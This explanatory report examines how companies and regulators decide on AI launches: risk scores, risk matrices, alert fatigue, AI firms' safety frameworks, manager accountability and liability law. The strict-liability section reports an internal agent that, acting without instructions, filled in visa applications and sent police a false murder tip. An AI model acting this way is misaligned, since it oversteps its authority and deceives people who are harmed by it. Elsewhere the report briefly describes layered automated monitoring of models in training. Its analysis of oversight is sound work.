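In the second experiment, participants read an expert's report on the AI system before judging the second case. The report either criticised the system on ethical grounds or defended it. Some reports had what Cowgill and colleagues call a "scientific veneer". They came from a physicist, looked like mathematics papers and repeated their arguments in mathematical notation. The others were ordinary documents from a sociologist.

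The expert's opinion had the largest effect in either experiment. People who read a favourable report recommended the AI 1.1 standard deviations more strongly than people who read a critical one. Such a report may influence real managers less, since they have other sources of information and often a deadline, but the result suggests that people do listen to a clear verdict when they have neither.

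The effect of the mathematics is much more doubtful. Cowgill and colleagues found that it lowered adoption by 0.21 standard deviations when the report was critical. When the report was favourable, it raised adoption by only about 0.06, which could easily be due to chance. Their text gives this second figure as 0.27, but their table shows that 0.27 is the difference between the two effects (0.27 − 0.21 = 0.06).

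Even the 0.21 may be wrong. It comes from the answers to a yes-or-no question, where the estimated effect of every article and report reverses almost exactly once people imagine the six months of repairs. For example, −0.21 becomes +0.22, and the effect of the article comparing AI with people goes from +0.14 to −0.14. Opinions are unlikely to flip so neatly, so the cause is probably a data-processing error. The table above uses recommendations given on a scale, which don't have this problem. On that scale, the mathematics made no detectable difference to either kind of report, so reviewers have little reason to think adding equations will help.

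### How five scores become one

Companies want a single risk score partly because a manager with ten systems to approve may not read ten expert reports. *Quantitative AI Risk Assessments* (Piorkowski, Hind and Richards, 2022) describes how a company could produce such a score for a finished AI system. The company would measure how accurate the system is, whether it treats groups fairly, whether it leaks personal data, how well it resists attacks, and how well it can explain its decisions.

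For each of these, somebody must choose a measure and decide which values are acceptable. Fairness alone has more than 70 measures, which can give conflicting results. Somebody must then combine the measurements into a score for each area, and those scores into an overall score.

Averaging is the simplest way to combine the areas' scores, but it can badly understate the risk. Suppose each area gets a score from 0 (no risk) to 100, and the company forbids any launch with a combined score above 20. The table compares a rule that uses the average with one that uses the highest score.

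| Scores in the five areas | Average | Highest | Allowed by average? | Allowed by highest? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5, 5, 80 | 20 | 80 | Yes | No |
| 5, 5, 5, 5, 25 | 9 | 25 | Yes | No |
| 21, 21, 21, 21, 21 | 21 | 21 | No | No |

If the 80 is for fairness, the average rule lets the company launch a tool that is probably discriminating against applicants, yet it blocks a tool with no serious fault in any area. Averaging lets a good privacy score offset a bad fairness score, but good privacy doesn't compensate a rejected applicant for discrimination.

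The people who design the score can also change the result without changing the system. If they count fairness twice, the first tool's average rises from 20 to 30, which stops the launch. If they add a sixth area in which the tool poses no risk, the average falls to 17.

A rule based on the highest score prevents this dilution, but it produces more false alarms. If a sound system has a 5% chance of a falsely high score in each of five areas, and the errors are independent, the rule will stop it 23% of the time. A company could soften the rule by having a high score in one area trigger a second test instead of stopping the launch.

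Piorkowski and colleagues worked at IBM, which sells software for scoring AI risk, but they warn that a summary can hide critical information and that caveats tend to disappear when a score reaches people who aren't experts. They compare this to news reports that declare one candidate ahead in a poll when the gap is smaller than the margin of error. They didn't test how managers react to such scores. Domin and Klawitter's participants distinguished between types of harm, which is a reason to state the worst area in words next to the overall score.

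### When likelihood and severity are only grades

Many companies instead rate risks on a matrix, grading how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. The two grades determine a colour, such as green for a low risk and amber for a moderate one. In 2008, the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed that such a matrix can give very different risks the same rating and even rank risks in the wrong order. A typical matrix may correctly and unambiguously rank fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of risks.

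The simplest risk matrix has two grades for likelihood and two for severity. Suppose a company calls a fault likely if its probability is above 50% and severe if it would cost more than $50 million. A fault that is neither likely nor severe gets a green rating, and a fault that is only likely or only severe gets an amber rating.

| Fault | Probability | Cost | Rating | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
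| A | 45% | $45 million | Green | $20 million |
| B | 60% | $15 million | Amber | $9 million |
| C | 15% | $60 million | Amber | $9 million |

A manager who trusts the colours will deal with B and C first, although A has more than twice the expected cost of either. Fault A is just below both cut-offs, and the matrix doesn't show how close it is. Cox found that such errors can make a matrix worse than choosing at random when the more likely harms are less severe, which is a common pattern. An AI system, for example, may make many small mistakes and very rarely cause a disaster.

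*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats one of Cox's examples, in which a matrix from an American military standard misranks two environmental hazards. Matrices with more grades make smaller errors, but readers can misinterpret the grades. In the British government's register of national risks, each grade of likelihood covers probabilities about five times as high as the grade below, so a risk graded 4 is about 25 times as likely as one graded 2. A reader who sees the grades 1 to 5 may think it is only twice as likely.

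In *How People Understand Risk Matrices*, Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021) tested risk matrices on 2,699 people in two online experiments about imaginary floods. A matrix did not always help people understand the risks better than a short paragraph of text. People did better when the matrix's labels rose as steeply as the risks, for example 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. The participants in the first experiment were members of the British public rather than risk managers, and the main questions tested whether people understood the risks, so it is unclear whether better labels would lead a manager to stop more launches.

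### Why repeated warnings lose force

A clear and accurate warning may still fail if it is one of hundreds. Doctors who prescribe drugs on a computer see frequent alerts about allergies and dangerous combinations, and hospital studies have generally found that doctors override most of them. This is often called alert fatigue. Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt reported in 2013 that most people heeded browser warnings about malicious software, but that most Chrome users clicked through warnings about a site's security certificate. Certificate warnings often appear because someone set up a harmless site incorrectly.

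A high override rate doesn't always mean people are making mistakes. Suppose 5 of every 100 drug alerts matter. A doctor who overrides 90 of the 100 makes no dangerous error if the 10 she heeds include those 5, but she will usually miss 4 or 5 of them if she overrides alerts at random. The override rate is the same in both cases, so a hospital has to check which alerts its doctors override.

People may ignore repeated warnings because they have learned that most are false, or because they have stopped noticing them. There is some evidence for both. In 2015 Bonnie Anderson and colleagues scanned the brains of people looking at security warnings, and found that the response in visual areas dropped after a single repetition. It dropped less when the warning's appearance changed. In 2017 Jessica Ancker and colleagues found that clinicians accepted fewer clinical reminders as the number of repeats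 for the same patient rose, but found no sign that clinicians grew tired of a newly introduced alert over time. This suggests that pointless repetition was the main problem.

A manager who decides on launches may approve only a few systems a year, with weeks to think about each and a report written by people they know. They are unlikely to dismiss a report out of habit, as a browser user might click away a familiar warning, so it would be wrong to apply override rates from hospitals or browsers to launches.

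Managers can still conclude from experience, perhaps wrongly, that warnings don't matter. In the earlier example, a third of the systems that reviewers flagged were harmful. A manager who overrides five flags has a 13% chance of launching only harmless systems. If half of all harm stays hidden for years, the chance of seeing no harm after five overrides rises to 40%. Many managers will then conclude that the reviewers worry too much. Managers who heed a flag don't learn whether it was right, because nobody finds out what a cancelled system would have done.

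Reviewers can help by keeping a record of their past warnings and what happened after each one, including harm that appeared late. They can also save their strongest language for the most serious faults. If reviewers rate every system amber, the rating doesn't help managers decide.

Alert fatigue is a more direct danger for staff who watch AI models during training and testing, because their alerts may arrive at any hour and often be false. To limit this, OpenAI uses layers of automated checks. Detectors that need little compute scan all activity and pass only what looks suspicious to more thorough ones. The most serious alerts go to staff in safety, security and research. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, the company expects them to pause the work. This makes stopping the default, whereas a doctor can usually dismiss an alert and carry on.

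Making a warning hard to override can also cause harm. In a hospital trial that Brian Strom and colleagues published in 2010, an alert made it very hard for doctors to prescribe two drugs together that interact dangerously. The alert changed prescriptions far more than the usual procedure did, but the researchers ended the trial early because some patients had to wait for treatment they needed.

### Limits in AI companies' safety frameworks

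A company can also decide in advance which results will stop a deployment. This helps because nobody yet knows whose product the limit will block or how much the company will have spent on it. The leading AI companies have published such commitments in safety frameworks, although most of their limits are not numerical.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. It addresses harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Each area has two levels, High and Critical. For example, a model is Critical for cyberattacks if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

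The framework sets out a procedure for deciding whether to release a model:

1. Staff run automated tests. They have already fixed which results would suggest that a model has reached one of the levels.
2. An internal Safety Advisory Group decides whether the model has reached the level, taking other evidence into account.
3. If it has, staff describe the planned safeguards, and the group judges whether these reduce the risk enough.
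4. OpenAI's leaders accept or reject the group's recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees their decision.

OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a model rated High, and during development for one rated Critical. Staff also set a threshold for how effective each safeguard must be. But the employees in the advisory group weigh all the evidence together, so a launch depends on whether they and their bosses consider the safeguards good enough.

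These levels also measure what a model can do rather than how much harm it is likely to cause. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) argues that a model's abilities are only the source of risk. A weaker model that millions of people can use may do more damage than one that can break into banks but is available to hardly anyone. The paper proposes estimating the probability and size of the harm, so that companies and regulators can compare the estimate with a limit.

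*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) also looks for limits of this kind. It scored one company 0% on whether the company had stated how much risk it would tolerate as a probability and a severity, although the company had expressed interest in measuring risk. Outsiders could check a numerical limit more easily. But nobody has good data on how often AI will cause a disaster that has never happened, so a company that wanted to launch could probably find a plausible estimate below its limit.

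### What OpenAI and Anthropic changed

A company can change a risk limit that it set for itself. OpenAI had previously said that it would not release any model with more than a "medium" risk, according to Fortune (2025). Its April 2025 revision allows it to release a model rated High if the safeguards are sufficient. The change is smaller than it sounds because the old rule applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, so a dangerous model with good enough safeguards could have passed under either version.

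OpenAI dropped the "low" and "medium" levels because they had played no part in how it applied the framework. It also removed political persuasion and other forms of manipulation, which it said didn't fit its definition of severe harm and would be dealt with through other rules. More generally, it argued that it needed tests that could keep up with its more frequent releases, and that stronger models would require more planning for safeguards.

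The revision also allows OpenAI to lower its safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change publicly. Its safeguards must still be stronger than the rival's.

OpenAI added that last condition to prevent a race to the bottom, and it does prevent one between two companies that both follow the rule. If both have safeguards of strength 10, neither can lower them first. But a reckless third company can lead both to weaken their safeguards. If it launches with safeguards of strength 4, the other two could go down to 5, provided they judged that this would add little to the overall risk.

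The Critical level was the hardest part of the framework to apply. The 2025 text required OpenAI to "halt further development" of a Critical model until the company had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation for managing the most serious risks. On 18 August, less than two weeks after OpenAI concluded that its Astra model might be Critical, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework.

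OpenAI's reason for the rewrite was that models were approaching levels that had been hypothetical when it wrote most of the document. It also wanted the new version to cover the risks of training and testing, and it had already tightened its monitoring and security. So OpenAI had reasons for the rewrite other than escaping a limit. But OpenAI released Astra as a Critical model 16 days after announcing it. The 2025 text contains no Critical standard for outsiders to compare the safeguards with, only the instruction to halt until one exists.

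Anthropic made a more fundamental change. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the first version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, committed it to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of ability. Version 3.0 replaced that commitment in February 2026. According to its table of contents, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) begins with recommendations for the whole industry, followed by a roadmap for safety work and risk reports that outsiders review. An appendix covers commitments related to competitors.

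Anthropic (2026) said that, after learning about the policy's benefits and shortcomings for more than two years, it wanted to keep what worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. Reports with outside review may reveal more than a promise to pause that nobody has yet seen the company keep. But the main attraction of a fixed limit was that a manager knew in advance that a particular result would stop the launch, and the reports don't provide that.

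Anthropic issued four more versions of its policy between April and July 2026. Frequent revisions may mean that a company is learning quickly or that its limits are not very firm. Anthropic's policy page (2026) links to copies with the changes marked, so outsiders can judge each revision.

A company without a fixed limit can still hold back a model. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that Anthropic postponed a release to strengthen protections against unauthorised hacking. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said he could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied" with progress by January. Outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the company has met that condition, because it depends on the leaders' own judgement.

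When a company changes a limit, it helps to know whether a model was about to exceed it. A change made a year before that point is more likely to reflect what the company has learned about risk. If a model is already waiting for release, the company could publish its verdict under both the old and new rules, so readers would know whether the change had made the launch possible.

### Scores just under the limit

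A team whose system scores 22 against a limit of 20 doesn't need to raise the limit if it can get the score down to 20. If many teams do this, scores will bunch at or just under the limit, with few just above it. Adriana Camacho and Emily Conover found such a pattern in Colombia, where the government used a poverty score to decide who qualified for social programmes. After local officials learned how the score worked, unusually many households scored just on the eligible side of the cut-off.

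There seems to be no similar study of AI risk scores, and companies publish too few scores for outsiders to do one. But bunching could easily happen without anyone making up a result. Suppose a system's true score is 22, and test scores vary randomly around it with a standard deviation of 2 points. The system has a 16% chance of scoring 20 or less on one test. If the team runs three tests and reports only the lowest score, the chance rises to 40%. The team may sincerely believe that something went wrong with the other two tests.

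Bunching can also have an innocent cause. A team that repairs a tool until its score falls to 20 has made it safer, even if the team stops there because the limit gives it no reason to go further. A company could check for this by having someone else retest the systems that scored 18 to 20. The new scores should be about the same on average if the repairs were real, but many would be above 20 if the teams had picked their best results.

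Frameworks that use levels instead of scores may encourage something similar, such as a verdict that a model is High but just short of Critical. Astra is a counterexample, since OpenAI placed it above the threshold and accepted stricter security. But the label was also publicity for the model's capabilities, so a company may be less reluctant to report a dangerous ability than a fault such as racial bias. Companies could make it harder to choose a convenient result by deciding in advance how many tests to run and recording them all.

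## Do laws and personal accountability change the decision?

A company can raise its own risk limit when a product is about to exceed it, but it can't change a law. Lawmakers can also make the company pay for harm, or let a regulator punish the manager responsible. Laws written for AI are recent and some don't apply yet, so most of the evidence comes from surveys, laboratory experiments and banking.

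### What managers planned after reading about regulation

*Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns* (Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on how American managers react to the prospect of regulation. An earlier version, *How Would AI Regulation Change Firms' Behavior?* (Lee, Larsen and colleagues, 2019), gives the results in more detail.

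The researchers surveyed 1,245 managers online in August 2019. All worked in healthcare, transport or retail, at organisations with at least 50 employees. Everyone read a paragraph about the benefits of adopting AI early. The comparison group then read that managers need to think about transparency, bias, safety and privacy, with no mention of the law. Each of the other four groups read about one kind of regulation instead:

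- **A general AI law.** The Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill then before Congress, would make firms disclose how their AI systems work and report their effects on safety, fairness and privacy.
- **The industry's own regulator.** Healthcare managers read about the FDA, transport managers about the road safety agency and retail managers about the Federal Trade Commission.
- **Existing law.** Firms that use AI can already face claims for negligence or for discrimination in hiring.
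- **Data privacy law.** California's Consumer Privacy Act was due to take effect in 2020.

Managers then estimated the number of business processes, from 0 to 10, in which they would adopt AI in the following year. They also rated the importance of various ethical issues. The table shows how each group differed from the comparison group. The adoption figures are percentages of the overall average of 3.4 processes, and the other columns are roughly in standard deviations.

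| Kind of regulation | Planned adoption | Concern for safety | Concern for bias | Concern for transparency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General AI law | −16% | +0.24 | +0.04 | +0.04 |
| Industry's own regulator | −11% | +0.30 | +0.15 | +0.22 |
| Existing law | −18% | +0.25 | +0.01 | +0.16 |
| Data privacy law | −13% | +0.19 | +0.13 | +0.16 |

All four groups cared significantly more about safety than the comparison group did. The differences in concern for bias could all have been due to chance, and only the group that read about its own regulator clearly differed on transparency. Managers who read about the general law hardly changed their view of bias, although the text said that firms would have to report on it. The comparison group had also just read about bias, so the experiment measures the effect of adding a legal threat to an ethical reminder.

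The 16% fall in planned adoption is about half a process per manager, or 0.2 standard deviations. Lee and colleagues conclude that regulation by an industry's own agency discourages adoption less than a general law does, but the two effects differ by only 0.17 processes, less than the margin of uncertainty around either. The transport managers also read that their agency wanted to remove barriers to self-driving vehicles, so that group's text was partly about deregulation. Brookings' *How does information about AI regulation affect managers' choices?*, the researchers' own summary, counts all four texts as reducing adoption, although the 11% fall could be due to chance.

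The drop in planned adoption came mainly from firms with revenue below $10 million, which find it harder to afford lawyers and paperwork. Planned adoption fell by between 23% and 28% in retail but did not change significantly among transport managers. Only about 15% of the participants were top executives, and all the participants were describing plans rather than making decisions.

### Fewer systems, but which ones?

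People who adopt less AI don't necessarily choose it more safely. The survey counted processes, so a program that schedules deliveries counted as much as one that rejects job applicants. Respondents also weren't told that any particular system had failed a test, so they had no warning to heed or override.

Of the 100 invented systems in the first section, 10 are harmful. A company might respond to a new law by dropping 16 of the 100. If it chooses them at random from all 100, it will drop 1.6 harmful systems on average. If it chooses them at random from the 27 that its reviewers flagged, it will drop an average of 5.3. The survey would show the same fall in adoption either way.

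A law can also make the choice worse if it sends a firm back to recruiters who are more biased than the software.

Some evidence suggests that managers would do more than cut back. Those who read about the general law would have spent 3 percentage points more of their AI budget on strategy, on top of an average of about 15%. Lee and colleagues say this shows that regulation makes firms "think". Some of that money might pay for better reviews, but the same managers would have spent about 2 points less on training employees to use AI, and less training could make faults harder to notice.

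When asked who is mainly responsible for ethical problems with AI at their own firm, 39% of the surveyed managers chose managers, 21% the companies that sell the software, 17% engineers, 17% the government and 4% the courts. Reading about regulation generally made no significant difference to these answers. So even a manager who takes a new law seriously may expect somebody else to deal with the problem.

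### Having to explain a decision

One remedy is to tell managers that they will have to explain their decisions. In *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed the research and found that accountability can reduce bias, have no effect or make bias worse. It works best when people learn about it before they form an opinion. It also helps if they don't know what their audience wants to hear, and if the audience is well informed and interested in how they reached the decision.

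The timing of accountability matters because people who have already taken a position tend to defend it. In a 1983 experiment, Philip Tetlock gave students evidence from a murder trial. Early evidence had too much influence on most of them, but not on those who knew before they read it that they would have to justify their verdict. Students who found this out only after reading the evidence did no better than those who never had to justify anything. A review committee that questions a manager after the launch date is public may get excuses. It would do better to tell the manager before the test results arrive that it will ask questions.

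People who know what their audience wants tend to provide it. *Do the Right Thing*, a study of accountability among managers, describes how this can happen in an advertising agency. Research staff answer to supervisors who like numbers, while the creative department values empathy and personal judgement. Having to justify a decision can push each group further towards its department's style, whether or not that style suits the decision. A product manager who answers to a sales director may therefore get better at defending a launch but not at judging its risk.

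Psychologists distinguish between accountability for the process and accountability for the outcome. Imagine that 20 managers each launch a tool with a 5% chance of causing a disaster. On average, one manager's launch will go wrong. A company that judges only outcomes will punish that manager and reward the other 19, who took the same risk. A company that judges the process will ask all 20 what they had read and why they went ahead.

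*Deescalation Strategies* (Simonson and Staw, 1992) is the best-known evidence that accountability matters for bad investments. It compared ways to stop people from putting more money into a losing project. One of the three most effective was to judge people on how they decided instead of on the result. Another was to make failure less threatening. The third, which is close to a risk limit, was to set a minimum target in advance and change policy if the project missed it.

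The finding that holding people accountable for outcomes keeps them committed to failing projects has not held up. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of process and outcome accountability on escalating commitment*, copied the original materials and procedure as closely as they could and did not get the same result. They also did not get it in a second experiment that made people feel even more accountable than in the original. Judging managers on process may still be sound advice, but it shouldn't rest on this finding.

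Judging people on results can also work well. In a ten-month forecasting tournament with more than a thousand participants, people who had to answer for their accuracy made better forecasts than those who had to answer for their reasoning. But forecasters make many forecasts and learn fairly quickly whether they were right. Managers get far less feedback on their launches, so their record depends more on luck, which is a reason to judge their process as well. However, managers judged on process may learn to prepare neat paperwork for the committee instead of making good decisions.

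### When the easiest decision to defend is the algorithm's

Accountability can also make people follow a machine against their better judgement. Mirko Kremer, Francis de Véricourt and Hossein Nikpayam ran a laboratory experiment in which one participant could follow or reject an AI system's recommendation. Another participant, acting as manager, then set the first one's bonus. Managers paid less to people who had rejected the recommendation, even when this was justified and led to a better result, according to a press release on ResponseSource. Gaskell, in *Managers Punish Employees For Not Using Gen AI To Make Decisions*, adds that the penalty was especially likely when the decision turned out badly.

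The researchers argue that such penalties teach people to ignore what they know. Neither account gives the number of participants or the size of the bonuses they lost, so it is hard to judge the press release's claim of a "huge over-reliance" on AI. A manager in the laboratory experiment also has little information besides the recommendation and the result, whereas a real manager can ask an employee to explain.

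*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models the same problem mathematically. In the model, a recommendation can change what decision-makers want as well as inform them, because a mistake made against the recommendation is worse for them than one made following it. For example, a judge may fear this when releasing a defendant rated as high-risk.

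For example, a manager might get 1 unit of blame for a mistake if she followed the recommendation and 3 if she didn't. If she believes the recommendation is wrong with probability *p*, she expects *p* units of blame for following it and 3(1 − *p*) for rejecting it. She will reject it only if *p* is above 75%, whereas she would do so above 50% if she got the same blame for both mistakes. If *p* is between 50% and 75%, she follows advice that she thinks is probably wrong.

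Fear of blame can discourage a manager from overriding a high risk score. But if a system's risk score is 15%, below the limit of 20%, and an engineer has found a fault that isn't reflected in the score, the same fear encourages the manager to launch. The manager can show the score to an inquiry to defend a launch, but has only the engineer's opinion to justify a delay.

Companies may still have good reason to discourage people from overriding algorithms. Victoria Angelova and colleagues reported in 2024 that 90% of the judges in one American bail court did worse than the algorithm when they overrode its recommendations. A rule against overrides would have improved most of those judges' decisions, but it would also have stopped the other 10% from overriding the algorithm. An employer could instead ask people to write down why they are overriding a recommendation, then check over time whose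 reasons were good.

### Putting a name to a decision

Britain has tried to make individual managers accountable by law. After the financial crisis, a parliamentary commission concluded in 2013 that top bankers had escaped responsibility by claiming ignorance or "hiding behind collective decision-making". The Senior Managers Regime began in banks in March 2016, and the government later extended it to insurers and most other financial firms. It works in three steps:

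1. The firm gives a named senior manager responsibility for each important area. A regulator must approve that person first.
2. The firm writes down what each senior manager is responsible for and keeps a map of how the responsibilities fit together.
3. If the firm breaks a rule in one of those areas, the regulator can fine or ban the manager, provided it proves that the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent the breach.

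The closest case to an AI launch involved ordinary banking software. In April 2018 TSB moved its 5.2 million customers to a new computer system, and many of them lost access to their accounts. In 2023 the Bank of England's regulatory arm fined Carlos Abarca, the bank's chief information officer, £81,620 after finding that he had not taken reasonable steps to make sure the bank supervised its main supplier properly, including checking whether the supplier was ready. TSB had already paid £48.65 million in fines.

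The regulator faulted Abarca for relying too easily on assurances, not for overriding a clear warning. The regime is therefore useful against managers who ask for a one-page summary to avoid hearing bad news, because they will find it hard to show that they took reasonable steps if they never asked for the full report.

In a 2020 evaluation by the same regulator, about 95% of the firms surveyed said the regime was improving individual behaviour. This is weak evidence, because the firms were answering the regulator that supervises them and there was no comparison group outside the regime. Regulators have fined few senior managers, which could mean that managers now take more care, or that it is hard to prove what a reasonable person would have done.

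Peter Koudijs, Laura Salisbury and Gurpal Sran studied bankers in New England in the 1860s and 1870s, who could lose personal property if their bank failed. New laws protected wives' property, but only for couples who married after the change, so a banker who married later could have less to lose than one in the same town who married earlier. Banks whose managers had married after the change borrowed more, broke lending rules more often and lost more in the depression that followed. The risk of losing their own property gave bankers a much stronger incentive to be careful than a fine that a regulator seldom imposes.

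Under a similar rule for AI, the hiring tool's reviewers would know exactly who had to read page 30. The rule would do little for applicants if the company named someone who couldn't refuse the launch. Named managers may also protect themselves by demanding more documents from junior staff, who would then have less time for tests.

Financial firms in Britain already have to apply these rules to AI. The regulators asked in 2022 whether they should create a separate responsibility for AI, and most respondents thought the existing ones were enough. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee urged the Financial Conduct Authority to explain how much senior managers need to know about the AI systems they answer for.

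### What EU law requires of organisations that use AI

The EU AI Act mostly gives duties to organisations rather than named executives. It calls the software company that makes the hiring tool a "provider" and the supermarket chain that uses it a "deployer". Since the tool is high-risk, Article 26 will require the chain to:

- use the tool according to the provider's instructions
- assign people to oversee it who have the necessary competence, training and authority
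- make sure that the data it feeds into the tool is relevant and representative, as far as it controls that data
- keep the tool's automatic records for at least six months
- tell applicants that it is using the tool, and tell its own workers before using a high-risk system on them
- monitor the tool, and if there is reason to think it poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities.

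The last duty matters most for overrides. If the chain's recruiters notice that the tool is rejecting far more Black applicants than white ones, a manager who keeps using it may be breaking the law. Breaching these duties can cost up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower caps for small firms.

The overseers must also be able to ignore or reverse the tool's output. That could help the employee who fears losing a bonus for disagreeing with an algorithm, although the requirement alone won't stop a manager from paying that employee less.

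Public bodies must also assess how most high-risk systems would affect people's fundamental rights before first using them. The same duty applies to private firms that provide public services, banks that score customers' credit and insurers that price life or health cover. The supermarket chain is exempt. A benefits agency would be covered, but the act's definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written by people, so these duties would probably not have applied to Robodebt's averaging formula.

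| Date | What applies to organisations that use AI |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | Bans on some uses, such as reading employees' emotions at work |
| August 2026 | Duty to label deepfakes and disclose some other uses |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, including hiring tools |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI built into products such as medical devices |

The duties for hiring tools were originally due to apply in August 2026, so a deployer that prepared on time now has competitors that can wait more than a year longer to comply. The act requires providers of high-risk systems to write down which managers and staff are responsible for what, but the company chooses whom to name.

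New York City has imposed such a duty since July 2023. Employers that use certain automated hiring tools must publish the results of an independent bias audit, including the ratio behind the four-fifths rule. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked the websites of 391 employers and found audit results for only 18. They couldn't tell how many of the rest were breaking the law, because the law covers only tools that largely replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether their tools do. The law also doesn't forbid employers to use a tool with a poor result, so the supermarket chain could publish its 74% result and keep using the tool.

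### Paying for harm without proof of fault

Lawmakers can also let a company decide whether to launch a system, but change what it has to pay if the system causes harm. Under ordinary negligence law, a victim usually has to prove that the company was careless. Strict liability removes that requirement. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, compares it to the law on dangerous animals, under which a tiger's owner pays for any injury the tiger causes, whatever precautions the owner took.

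Kahn links growing interest in the idea to AI agents that act without instructions. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that one of its internal agents had tried to fill in visa applications and had sent the police a false tip about a murder. Neither action had much effect. But if such an agent did serious damage, a victim might find it very hard to show which employee had been careless.

To see what strict liability would change, take the hiring tool that earns $10 million and has a 5% chance of causing $400 million in harm. Suppose the company can spend $3 million on a repair that lowers the chance to 2%. Under negligence law, a court would find that a company that made the repair had taken enough care, so it would owe nothing. If the company launched the tool without the repair, victims would be able to prove fault a fifth of the time.

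| Expected profit, in $ million | Negligence | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|
| Launch without the repair | 6 | −10 |
| Repair, then launch | 7 | −1 |
| Don't launch | 0 | 0 |

Negligence law is enough to make the company repair the tool. But the repaired tool still causes $8 million of expected harm, more than the $7 million it earns after the repair. Only strict liability makes the company count that harm, so it cancels the launch.

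Strict liability also gives the company a reason to listen to its reviewers. They might report that the repair had worked better than expected and lowered the chance of harm to 1%. The company would make $7 million either way under negligence law, so the report wouldn't matter, but under strict liability the report would change an expected loss of $1 million to an expected profit of $3 million.

Negligence law can make a company prefer not to know about a risk. If the repair cost $5 million, the company would make $5 million by repairing the tool and an average of $6 million by launching it without the repair. A written warning might raise the victims' chance of proving fault from 20% to 60%, which would turn that $6 million profit into an average loss of $2 million. The manager could respond by heeding the warning, or by asking the reviewers not to put the next one in writing. Under strict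 liability, the company owes the same compensation whether or not it knew about the risk, so it gains much less from avoiding written warnings.

Europe will adopt a limited version from 9 December 2026, when EU countries must start applying a new product liability directive that explicitly covers software, including AI. Victims will have to prove that a product was defective, but not that its maker was careless. They can claim for death, injury, damaged property and lost data. The directive doesn't cover discrimination, so it wouldn't help the rejected applicants.

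### Objections to strict liability

A company can't pay more than it has. If the hiring company were worth only $50 million, its expected cost without the repair would be 5% of $50 million, or $2.5 million. It would expect to make $7.5 million by launching the tool unrepaired and $6 million by repairing it first, so even under strict liability it would skip the repair. This limit matters most for the worst disasters, which could cost more than any AI company owns. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who supports strict liability for AI, has proposed requiring insurance and awarding extra damages in smaller cases that could easily have become catastrophes. Insurers would then have a reason to read the test results, though they would have little data for setting a price.

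Strict liability can also block launches that would do more good than harm, because the company pays for the harm but may not receive all the benefit. If the repaired tool saved clients $5 million that the company couldn't charge them for, the launch would leave society $4 million better off. But the company itself would lose $1 million, so it wouldn't launch.

Even if the law no longer required proof of fault, victims would still have to show that the system caused their loss. The change wouldn't help an applicant who gets a short rejection email and doesn't know that software was involved.

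Kahn adds that strict liability could hold back open-source AI and lead AI companies to enter their customers' lines of business. A developer that gives a model away earns little or nothing from each use and can't control what people do with it, yet it might have to pay for all the damage. A company that sells access to a model has more control, but if it must pay for its customers' mistakes, it may decide to offer legal advice or screen job applicants itself.

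There is some evidence that liability affects other firms in the supply chain. Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo studied American companies that supplied plastics for medical implants. When lawsuits over faulty implants reached these suppliers around 1990, some stopped selling to implant makers, and innovation in implants fell sharply. The suppliers earned little from implants compared with what a lawsuit could cost them. An AI company might likewise stop selling a general-purpose model to hospitals but keep selling it to advertisers. Patients would then avoid harm from the model's mistakes but also lose the benefit of its correct diagnoses.
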